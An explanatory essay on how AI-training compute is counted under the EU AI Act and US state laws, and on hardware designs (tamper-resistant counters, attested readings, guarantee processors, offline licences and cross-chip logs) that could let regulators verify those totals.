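The first revision of the AI Act, a 2026 regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the 10^25 threshold. It postponed or changed many of the Act's other rules, but the threshold is still "greater than" 10^25 in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act as of 30 July. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and must do so when the number no longer reflects the state of the art. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have done so or to have replaced the 2025 guidelines.

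The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and that enforcement has begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

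California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, so it is unclear whether recomputation counts. Suppose the chips did 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a quarter of them were recomputation. The European method gives 9 × 10^25. California's wording, read literally, gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the state's threshold and matches what a chip counter would show.

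New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, which would have included some models that the European method leaves out. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and the two laws' definitions are probably now much alike.

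The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the AI Office's requests, describes this exclusion as a loophole, because a dangerous model may do harm during internal testing. It contrasts the European approach with SB 53, which it says counts retraining toward the total. A counter would register an unreleased model's operations like any others, but in Europe it might be hard to say which duty they triggered.

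### A reading of 1.5 × 10^25 for a run of 10^25

Suppose the counters on a cluster show 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the developer declared at 10^25, and the developer explains that the difference of 5 × 10^24 was recomputation. A model at exactly 10^25 is not above the threshold, so whether the developer has extra duties depends on this explanation.

Recomputation is a normal part of training. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Keeping all of them takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards most of them and repeats parts of the forward pass to get them back. The repeated multiplications use the same weights and inputs as the first time, and a performance counter counts them the same way.

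However, recomputation usually adds at most a third to the countable work, because repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. Recomputation is then a quarter of the total, and a run with 10^25 FLOP of countable work would give a reading of about 1.33 × 10^25, not 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may have mistakenly counted recomputation as a third of the reading instead of a third of the declared figure. If not, about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP needs another explanation, such as padding, evaluations on the same chips, or an unusual scheme that repeats some layers more than once. Very long texts could also change the ratio, because attention uses compute that the short formula omits.

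So a verifier could reject some claims about recomputation without seeing inside the run, but couldn't confirm the others from the counter's reading alone. If full recomputation accounted for a quarter of the 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the remainder would be 1.125 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. To confirm a claim, the verifier would need the training software's settings, which specify the layers it recomputes, and some assurance that the developer used those settings throughout the run.

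### What the 30% margin does near the threshold

The European Commission defines its 30% margin as a share of the developer's reported estimate. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is just above the 10^25 threshold, so a developer could in good faith report an acceptable estimate of 8 × 10^24 for a model that had passed the threshold.

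With a 30% margin of error, an estimate E is safely below the threshold only if 1.3 × E is no more than 10^25, so E must be at most about 7.7 × 10^24. It is safely above only if 0.7 × E is more than 10^25, so E must be about 1.43 × 10^25 or more. Between those figures, the estimate alone cannot show whether the model is above the threshold. The margin is a standard of accuracy and does not entitle anybody to subtract 30% from a figure they believe is correct. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in them.

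One reason for such a wide margin is that developers have to make the first estimate before training starts. If it is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they should keep monitoring the total during training and for as long as they develop the model. A counter would help with this monitoring. If it were accurate to 5% and recorded only countable work, a reading of 8 × 10^24 would mean a true figure between 7.6 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24, which is clearly below the threshold. But that accuracy is little help when a quarter of the reading might be recomputation.

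### When jobs share a chip

Large pre-training runs usually have exclusive use of their chips for weeks, so it is fairly easy to tell which operations belong to them. The cluster's scheduling software logs which chips each job used and when, and someone can add up the counter readings for those periods. But the split between jobs depends on a log that belongs to the developer, so it is only as trustworthy as that log, even if the total count is accurate.

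It is harder to attribute operations to a training run when jobs share a chip, because tensor-pipe activity is measured for the whole chip rather than for each program. If two jobs take turns many times a second and the chip shows 60% activity over a 30-second window, one job might account for 50 percentage points and the other for 10, or each for 30. Reading the same counter more accurately would not help determine the split. The energy total can't be used to distinguish the jobs either, because both draw power through the same chip.

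Software could read the counter at every switch between jobs, as the metering routine in Multics did, but the developer controls that software. An administrator can also split an H100 into up to seven hardware partitions with separate readings, which works if each partition runs one job. Neither method helps when a single program does two kinds of work, such as generating text for customers and for a future training set. Such a program has no equivalent of the key that IBM's engineers turned when they switched from the customer's work to maintenance.

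### Can anyone isolate the compute for synthetic data?

Developers have a reasonable objection to counting synthetic data on these terms. A company may use one large pool of chips to answer customers, help its programmers, test models and generate training data, often with the same model and in the same batch of requests. Staff may decide months later which of the text to train on. On this view, nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the data, and a rule requiring companies to report it would encourage them to make up figures.

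Part of the answer is that the developer doesn't have to isolate it on the chip. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a count of generated tokens is enough for a fair estimate. Companies already count tokens because they charge customers by the token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps the best trillion to train another model of the same size:

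- generating all 10 trillion tokens costs 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- training once on the trillion that remain costs 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Generation uses more than three times as much compute as training here. Counting only the samples that the developer kept would reduce the generation figure to 2 × 10^23 and the combined total from 2.6 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^23. The difference would be greater if a larger model generated the samples. The data rule is therefore worth keeping even though it is awkward, at least for developers who keep only a small share of their samples.

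If the records are too poor for even a token count, the developer could assign the whole shared pool to the model as an upper limit. That would be harsh on a company with many customers, but would give it a reason to keep better records. The 30% margin also leaves room for approximation.

These replies work better for an honest developer than for a verifier, who has to trust the labels on the token counts and has no independent evidence from the chip of which tokens became training data. The declared totals may also exceed the counter's total. If three models train on the same private dataset, the guidelines appear to count all the compute used to generate it toward each model. If generating the dataset took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the three declared totals would together include 6 × 10^24 FLOP for work that the chips did once. Their sum would then exceed the counter's total by 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even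 if nobody had made a mistake.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes generation and training in a single run. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then changes the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

When a model attempts a problem during training, it runs the same kind of forward passes as when it answers a customer. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating them takes 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP. If the developer trains on all 16, the updates take 9.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and generation is a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only two, the updates take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, and generation is 73% of the total. Counting only the operations that look like training would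 miss most of the compute in the second case.

The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning. Under their general rule, the model's attempts should count because they contribute to its capabilities, and the example of the 100 samples suggests that failed attempts count as well. The guidelines exclude the training of reward models, which score attempts, and of value functions, which predict how well an attempt will turn out. They do not specify whether running a reward model to score the attempts counts, though the general rule seems to include it. California's statute names reinforcement learning but does not specify which parts of it count toward the total.

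Erben and colleagues recommend including everything by default and making exclusions only under clear criteria. But their wording covers computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it's debatable whether an attempt that the developer discards contributes directly. They also note that self-play, in which a system learns from games or exercises against itself, relies heavily on the kind of computation normally associated with using a model. As developers rely more on such methods, the distinction between training a model and running it becomes less useful for deciding what to count.

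The same operations can change category later. A model answers a customer in March, which is ordinary use. If the developer trains on that conversation in June and the conversation is not public, the answer becomes private synthetic data, and on a literal reading the forward passes from March now belong in the total. Similarly, an evaluation is diagnostic while staff only look at the scores, but it becomes part of training once the scores help to adjust the parameters. A counter could therefore have recorded every operation correctly in March, before anyone knew which total should include it.

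### What the total indicates about capability

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is useful because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, but it doesn't show what the model learned. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess, which is not a general-purpose model even though it used ten times the usual compute for one.

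A given total also yields better performance over time, because developers find ways to use computation more efficiently. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from models of roughly the previous decade, that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace has held, performance that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10^23 in December 2026. The range of halving times puts the figure between 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24. Even an accurate counter would show any of these totals as below the European threshold.

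Industry has asked for a higher threshold. Euronews (2025) quoted CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining that the Omnibus proposal missed the chance to raise "the outdated compute threshold". The disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold is partly about its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a certain dangerous thing has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models has to rise as leading developers spend more.

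Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and suggest using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as efficiency improves. The AI Act takes a similar approach. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not regard this as a fixed level. Under this approach, a model could match the best models of 2024 and still fall outside the presumption. However, according to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

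Some of a model's ability now comes from computation done after training. Erben and colleagues note that systems such as OpenAI's o1 get better answers by doing more computation on each question. Two copies of a model have the same training total, but the one given more time on a hard problem may solve it while the other fails.

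## Keeping the count from being reset or forged

None of these accounting rules helps if the owner of the chips can change the total. A developer near a threshold has reason to want a low reading and may have the machine to itself between inspections. A counter that a verifier could rely on has to meet four requirements:

- the total survives when the chip loses power
- nobody can make the total go down
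- the total reflects what the chip really did
- the reading reaches the verifier unaltered

Most counters on today's GPUs are too easy to reset. The energy total returns to zero whenever an administrator reloads the driver. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that users can also reset the performance counters, which is convenient for debugging but makes them unsuitable as a record.

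### Totals that survive a power cut

A monotonic counter is a register whose value can only increase and is kept when the power is off. AI chips already seem to use something similar for their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, and this number can only rise, so the owner cannot reinstall an old version with known flaws. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, infers from NVIDIA's product literature that the H100 has this protection.

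Firmware versions change rarely, though, while an H100 that is 50% active at 1,650 MHz does 4.5 × 10^14 operations every second, too many for any permanent memory to record individually. Flash memory, the most likely candidate, is slow to write and wears out with rewriting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running total in fast memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, and copying it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would hold enough energy for one last copy if the power went off. Hourly copying would write to flash about 43,800 times in five years, which the more durable kinds can probably withstand.

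If the capacitor failed, a power cut would lose up to an hour of counting, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 0.14% of a month's work, so occasional accidents would hardly matter, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that designers also have to plan for deliberately timed power cuts. A chip without a capacitor could instead add a fixed amount to its total at every start-up. If that amount covered an hour's work at top speed, the total might be too high but never too low. For the H100 in the example, one restart a day would make the total 5% to 9% too high. The chip's owner probably wouldn't accept that error, even if a verifier did.

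### Fuses and antifuses

Some memory can change only once. A fuse starts as a connection that the chip can break, and an antifuse starts as a gap that a high voltage permanently closes. Neither change can be undone, so a count stored in them cannot go down.

Ordinary binary numbers don't work in this kind of memory, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) means clearing three bits. The counter has to use one fuse for each event instead. O'Gara and colleagues think this is practical only for events that are rare and whose total stays low, such as activating a licence.

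At 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP a day, the H100 in the example would do about 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP in five years. Ordinary memory can hold that number in 76 bits, but a tally of 2,000 antifuses could reach it only if each stood for about 22 hours of work. A designer could combine the two, with a fast counter to track the work within each 22-hour period and an antifuse to record each completed period, much as 400 turns of Vitruvius's carriage wheel released one stone. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

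### How well a chip's age shows its use

Engineers have already designed fuse-based usage counters to detect recycled chips, which dealers take from scrapped equipment and sell as new. *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) describes two types of sensor, one of which pairs counters with a block of antifuse memory to record how long the chip has been in use. Its precision depends on how much use each antifuse represents, so a design that wrote one antifuse every hour could measure time to within about an hour, as long as the chip stayed on.

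The other type relies on transistors getting slightly slower with use. *Silicon odometer* (2007) describes a circuit that measures this slowing with two ring oscillators, loops of logic gates whose output flips at a rate set by the speed of the gates. One oscillator ages under voltage while the other rests, and the circuit measures how often the two come back into step.

Suppose the rested oscillator runs at 100 MHz and the aged one at 99 MHz. They come into step once every 100 cycles of the rested one. If further use slows the aged oscillator by 0.01 MHz, they come into step every 99 cycles. A slowdown of about 0.01% has changed the count by a whole cycle, whereas someone counting only the aged oscillator's cycles would need to count about 10,000 of them to notice. The 2007 test chip could detect changes in delay 50 times smaller than earlier methods could. A later design, *An All BTI (N-PBTI,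 N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer*, measures frequency to within 0.01% and interrupts the ageing for only four microseconds to do so. (BTI, or bias temperature instability, is one of the processes that slow transistors.)

These figures describe how precisely the circuits measure speed, but the circuits measure use much less precisely. In a common model of this kind of ageing, the slowdown grows with roughly the sixth root of time. Doubling the hours then increases the slowdown by only 12%, and an error of 1% in the slowdown becomes an error of about 6% in the hours. Heat and voltage also affect the rate of ageing, so two chips with the same hours of use can slow by different amounts.

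Signs of ageing in a chip are good enough for telling a used chip from a new one. According to *Silicon Dating* (2020), systems based on ring oscillators can identify recycled chips with more than 99% accuracy within a month of moderate use. *Differential Aging Sensor using Sub-threshold Leakage Current to Detect Recycled ICs* argues that these systems need better resolution to detect short periods of use. It proposes a sensor based on leakage current and tests it in simulation. *Silicon Dating* reports that its authors knew of no system that included ageing-detection hardware.

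Such a sensor might reveal that an AI chip had run for a year when its owner had declared it idle. It couldn't provide a total in FLOP, because a transistor's age does not indicate what it was calculating.

### Signed readings

A register that cannot go down will still hold a wrong total if the signals feeding it are wrong, so those signals need protection too. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "secure meter" for a performance counter that the user cannot reset. It could count arithmetic operations, Tensor Core use, or data moving to memory and to other chips. Inspectors can also compare readings from several meters. If a chip drew 700 watts for a week but reported almost no arithmetic, they would want to know why. The ratio of joules to operations varies so much between programs that this check would catch only large discrepancies.

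The last requirement, an unaltered reading, is the easiest to meet with existing technology. The method is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip combines this number with its identity and its current total, and signs them with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which it looks up in a registry.

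If anyone changes the total in transit, the signature no longer matches. The random number shows that the reading is new, not a copy from months ago when the total was lower. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key exists elsewhere.

Ansari reports that the H100 can already sign statements of this kind, with keys that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA built the feature for cloud computing, where customers want assurance that nobody else can read their data. Using it to check on the GPU's owner is harder, because the owner can open the case and the H100's protections do not cover physical attacks. A signature also cannot show that the total was correct when the chip signed it.

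### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is small and auditable. It monitors the chip's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor and protects the measurements and keys from physical tampering. The certificate can confirm that a run followed a rule without revealing anything else about the model, which matters to developers who want to keep their methods secret.

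Chipmakers could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself, where its signals would be hardest to tamper with, but this would take years and could not help with chips already in use. Others could add one sooner by plugging it into a spare slot or replacing the server's network card, but an added processor is easier to separate from the chip it is supposed to monitor.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls. That component may also have to encrypt the data. They estimate that encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11% of an H100's computing power, compared with about 3% for traffic on the fast links to neighbouring GPUs and about 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. Governments that don't trust each other would all need to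 trust the guarantee processor, so Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result when their outputs differ.

Manufacturers have decades of experience building secure enclosures for small cryptographic processors. One common design runs a fine conductor through the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts into it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the device is unplugged. Another design derives the secret key from the physical characteristics of the enclosure, so that opening it destroys the key. This needs no battery but can take seconds to respond, which is too slow for some attacks. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, and know of no public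 break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

AI chips are harder to enclose because they get so hot. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that carries the heat away has to pass through the enclosure or exchange heat at its walls. Sealing a whole rack would be quicker than designing an enclosure for every type of chip, but anyone who broke into it would reach all the chips at once. Repairs are also a problem, because an inspector would prefer that nobody ever open the rack. If 2% of chips failed each year, a rack of 72 would have a 77% chance of at least one failure in its first year, so it would need spare chips inside.

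### Three ways to build the meter

Ansari compares the enclosed guarantee processor with two other designs. The simplest reuses the chip's existing performance counters.

The other, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), spreads the job across thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. It holds an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence from a regulator increases the allowance, and every operation the block permits reduces it by one. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its function, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

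| Design | Added hardware | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many security blocks | Up to 40,000 transistors per block; 10,000 blocks take about 0.5% of an H100 | Disabling a few blocks does not unlock the chip | The blocks lie across the whole chip with no single protective boundary |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | A separate processor and a tamper-detecting enclosure | The defences can concentrate on one boundary | It is a single point of failure |
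| Existing performance counters | Little or none | Lowest cost | Firmware can reach them, and NVIDIA did not build them to resist tampering |

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect a block, judging by the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. Designers could make each block larger, though, since blocks five times the size would still take up only 2.5% of an H100, or they could use fewer blocks. A bigger problem may be fitting thousands of blocks into a chip's layout without slowing the chip down or introducing faults.

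Although Ansari classes all three as metering designs, Petrie's blocks would make a poor odometer because they keep no permanent total, and switching off the chip erases any remaining allowance. The lasting record would be the regulator's list of licences. Petrie suggests that future versions could also keep a tamper-resistant log of the work they had permitted.

Ansari also says the published literature has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for encryption at least partly answer this, though they do not cover delays or the checks themselves.

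None of the designs is ready, though parts of two exist. H100s already contain the counters, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures power. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and only then could metered chips begin to replace older ones. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and keeping enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, because domestic prosecution is a risk for a company that tampers with a counter but not for a government that tampers with its own chips.

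### When a broken seal is enough

According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure for checking past use only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can open it without leaving traces. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust that chip's total and can assume the worst, such as that the chip has run at full speed since the last visit.

The inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. If a developer tampers with 500 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 100 chips are altered, the chance falls to 63%, but those chips can hide only about 1% of the cluster's work. A developer who wants to hide a large share of a training run has to alter many chips, which makes discovery likely. Detection depends on good seals, and Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals apparently were not good.

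Ansari therefore argues against demanding tamper-proof hardware. For companies and criminal groups, tampering only needs to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, which can afford almost any attack on a single chip, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material works on a similar principle.

Evidence of tampering does little to stop an owner who doesn't mind getting caught, such as a government that has decided to leave a treaty and train a forbidden model. To enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can get around the limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could destroy essential circuits with a surge of voltage, or permanently change antifuses throughout the chip. Such a mechanism must work within a fraction of a second, even when the chip is unplugged.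 It must also almost never go off by accident, because a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip, whereas one from a tamper-evident seal only leads to an inspection.

### Licences that run down

Some designs use a counter to ration computing instead of recording it. The counter starts with an allowance, counts down as the chip works and stops the chip at zero, like a prepaid electricity meter. Governance researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs a new licence from time to time but doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator.

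Petrie's 2024 design would add licences to existing GPUs through a firmware update. A licence is a small file that states a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number, and carries the regulator's signature. The chip then does the following:

1. It checks the signature, its own identity and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It permanently records the serial number, so that the same licence cannot work twice.
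3. It adds the licensed cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs, and at zero it stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence covers 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1,650 MHz, so in effect it limits how long the chip runs. In that time an H100 could do anything from almost no arithmetic to 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Petrie accepts this because the aim is only to switch chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives that track the chip's work more closely, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic and joules.

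The regulator's records also provide a rough odometer. If the regulator has issued 50 such licences for a chip and the mechanism has worked, the chip cannot have run for more than 5 × 10^16 cycles. The true figure may be lower, because in this design a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. Saving the balance would require memory that the chip could rewrite but the owner couldn't. A chip with secure monotonic counters could instead store two totals that only go up, the cycles licensed and the cycles used, and subtract one from the other to get the balance.

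A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its count reaches zero. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which unlicensed GPUs would run at 1% of their normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent, though not for restricting customers who are trying to train a forbidden model.

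### Saving up licences

Owners might save up licences. A chip with 26 spare one-week licences could keep running for six months after the regulator stopped issuing them, so withholding licences would not stop it quickly if a new danger were discovered.

Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip provides a signed statement that it has used the earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving licences expiry dates, which would require a clock that the owner can't change and that keeps accurate time while the chip is off. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design generate a new random number for each licence request, and the licence works only with that number. This probably makes it harder to collect licences in advance, but a running block could still build up a large allowance if the regulator approved requests too freely.

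Shorter licences would also limit stockpiling, but they would need renewing more often. A chip's fuses can limit how short they can be. If an existing chip has 100 spare fuse bits and uses one for each licence, its licences must last at least 18 days on average to cover five years. Daily licences over the same period would take about 1,800 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000 for blocks that store their licence count in antifuses. With very short licences, a network failure could also stop a data centre, so Petrie recommends that they last long enough for communication to be restored, perhaps several days. A regulator that withholds licences should therefore expect chips to keep working for days or weeks, even if nobody has stockpiled any.

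Firmware licensing should be much quicker to introduce than new hardware. In 2024 Petrie thought a basic version might take three months to develop and a more robust one six months. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as a research project. Part of the delay may be political, since few countries would willingly depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off. One proposed solution is to require several governments to sign each licence.

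### Caps that halt the chip

A compute cap sets a total that the chip cannot exceed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include such caps in a plan for pausing the development of dangerous AI. The hardware would count operations and automatically stop a run before it passed its authorised limit. They rate the caps highly for tamper resistance, but only if guarantee processors and secure enclosures become available, which they expect to take several years. They consider firmware licensing possible within a year but easier to circumvent.

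An error in a cap is more serious than an error in a meter. If a meter reads 7% too high, the developer can dispute the figure afterwards, but a cap with the same error would stop a permitted run at 93% of its allowed work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also avoid a cap on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller pieces. Ordinary large-scale training already splits the work across many chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes only 10^21 FLOP per chip, which the H100 in the example would do in 26 days. A cap low enough to prevent that run would also stop a chip that had spent the month on weather forecasts or hundreds of small models, and a developer with 100,000 chips could do the same run and stay under the cap by using each chip for less than three days. To limit a training run rather than the working life of a chip, the cap would have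 to apply to the combined count from all the chips in the run.

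## Adding up counts from many chips without counting twice

Adding up the readings of every chip in a run would count each operation once, but the verifier would have to rely on the developer's list of which chips were used. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, when it is using the whole data centre to train one model. Monitoring the network might expose this, since chips on the same run have to exchange data constantly. But the company could also split one long run into stages and declare each stage a separate model, and monitoring the network would not reveal this.

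Petrie and Aarne therefore propose tracking the data instead. For each result that leaves a chip, their method counts all the operations that could have contributed to it, including those on other chips.

### The counting procedure

The work falls to the component that carries all data into and out of each chip, which Petrie and Aarne call the Interlock. The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator turns the chip off for long enough that its memory loses everything, then turns it on again.
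2. The Interlock creates a new identity for this session and sets the session's count to zero. From then on it adds the chip's operations to that count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session whose work could have affected the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

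If L(s) is the receiver's count for session s and M(s) is the count in the arriving log, the rule in step 4 is

L(s) becomes the larger of L(s) and M(s)

and the total for the data is the sum of L(s) over all sessions. Keeping the higher count is correct because a session's count only goes up, so a reading of 2,400 already includes the work in an older reading of 2,000.

Petrie and Aarne illustrate the need for separate counts with two chips. Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single tally and added any tally it received, B's tally would reach 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, even though the two chips did only 3,000 operations in total. The table adds a third chip, C, which does 500 operations on its own and then sends its result to A.

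| Event | A's single tally | A's log by source | Sum of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B adds 1,000 and returns the result | 5,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C does 500 and sends its result | 5,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,500 |

Keeping a single tally and taking the larger number instead of adding can lose work. It gives the correct total when B replies, which is the larger of 2,000 and 3,000, but when C's result of 500 arrives, the tally stays at 3,000 and leaves out C's work.

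Adding tallies would cause an enormous error in real training, because chips exchange results at every step. Suppose two chips each do the same amount of work per step, then swap results, and each adds the other's tally to its own. After 10 steps each tally is about 100 times the true total, and after 20 steps about 52,000 times.

### Vector clocks and grow-only counters

Computer scientists worked out this kind of bookkeeping in the 1980s to establish whether one event on a network could have influenced another, which can be hard because the computers have no shared clock. With a vector clock, each computer keeps a list of event counts, one for every computer in the system, and sends the list with each message. The receiver compares the list with its own and keeps the higher count for each computer. *Who invented vector clocks?* traces the idea to Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who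 apparently arrived at it independently and published in 1988 and 1989.

Raynal and Singhal (1996) survey three versions of such clocks, which keep a single number, a list or a table. The single-number clock uses the rule that left C's work uncounted above. It gives the length of the longest chain of events leading to a result, which is enough to order events consistently but not to count them all.

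*A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) describes a more similar design, the grow-only counter. A website might use one to count visits across several servers. Each server keeps a list with one entry per server and increases only its own entry. Servers merge their lists by taking the higher number in each position, and the sum of the entries is the number of visits. The final total is the same even if messages arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. Petrie and Aarne's log has the same property, so chips can drop out during a run without making the count wrong, and no central computer has to collect the totals.

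The servers should all end up with the same number, but two unrelated training runs should keep separate logs for as long as they exchange nothing. A developer may also want a wrong count, which the servers' owner normally would not, so the arithmetic is only useful if the Interlocks are inside sealed enclosures.

### A count that stays with the data

This differs considerably from an odometer. The count that matters is attached to the data, not the chip, so the chip's own total can safely be reset to zero as long as the chip's data is erased too.

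Suppose the operator restarts chip A after the events in the table. The chip begins a new session, A2, with a count of zero. If it loads its earlier result, it also loads that result's log, and after 700 more operations the total is 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 700 = 4,200. If it starts from random numbers instead, the log contains only the new session, which is also correct because none of the earlier work contributed to the new model.

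The total that must survive a power cut is therefore stored with the files instead of on the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that any data leaving the system should carry a signed certificate with the detailed log. A developer could then save a half-trained model, load it months later on different chips, and still have the right total. They could also merge two saved models that share some training without counting that training twice, since the shared sessions would appear in both certificates.

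*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the records as receipts. A verifier can trace them back through a model's intermediate results to the random numbers the model started from. The guarantee processors could combine detailed receipts into a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations.

Some developers already attach records to their files for ordinary bookkeeping. *SLAI T-Rex (2026)*, a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a file that each stage of the work writes alongside its output, with a copy in a central registry, so anyone who receives the weights can look up where they came from. But the developer's software writes those files, and nothing prevents someone from editing them or passing on the weights without them.

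### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session's identity, 12 bytes for its count and one bit to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, far above the count any chip will reach in its lifetime. A million chips therefore need about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Entries for outside data take somewhat more space because each contains a 32-byte fingerprint.

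They consider a 30-megabyte log insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. A network card that handles 800 gigabits a second would take about 0.3 milliseconds to send it. That delay is acceptable when the message itself is a gigabyte, but some ways of dividing up a model require frequent messages of only a few megabytes, which is less than the log. The log for a run on 10,000 chips is much smaller, about 280 kilobytes.

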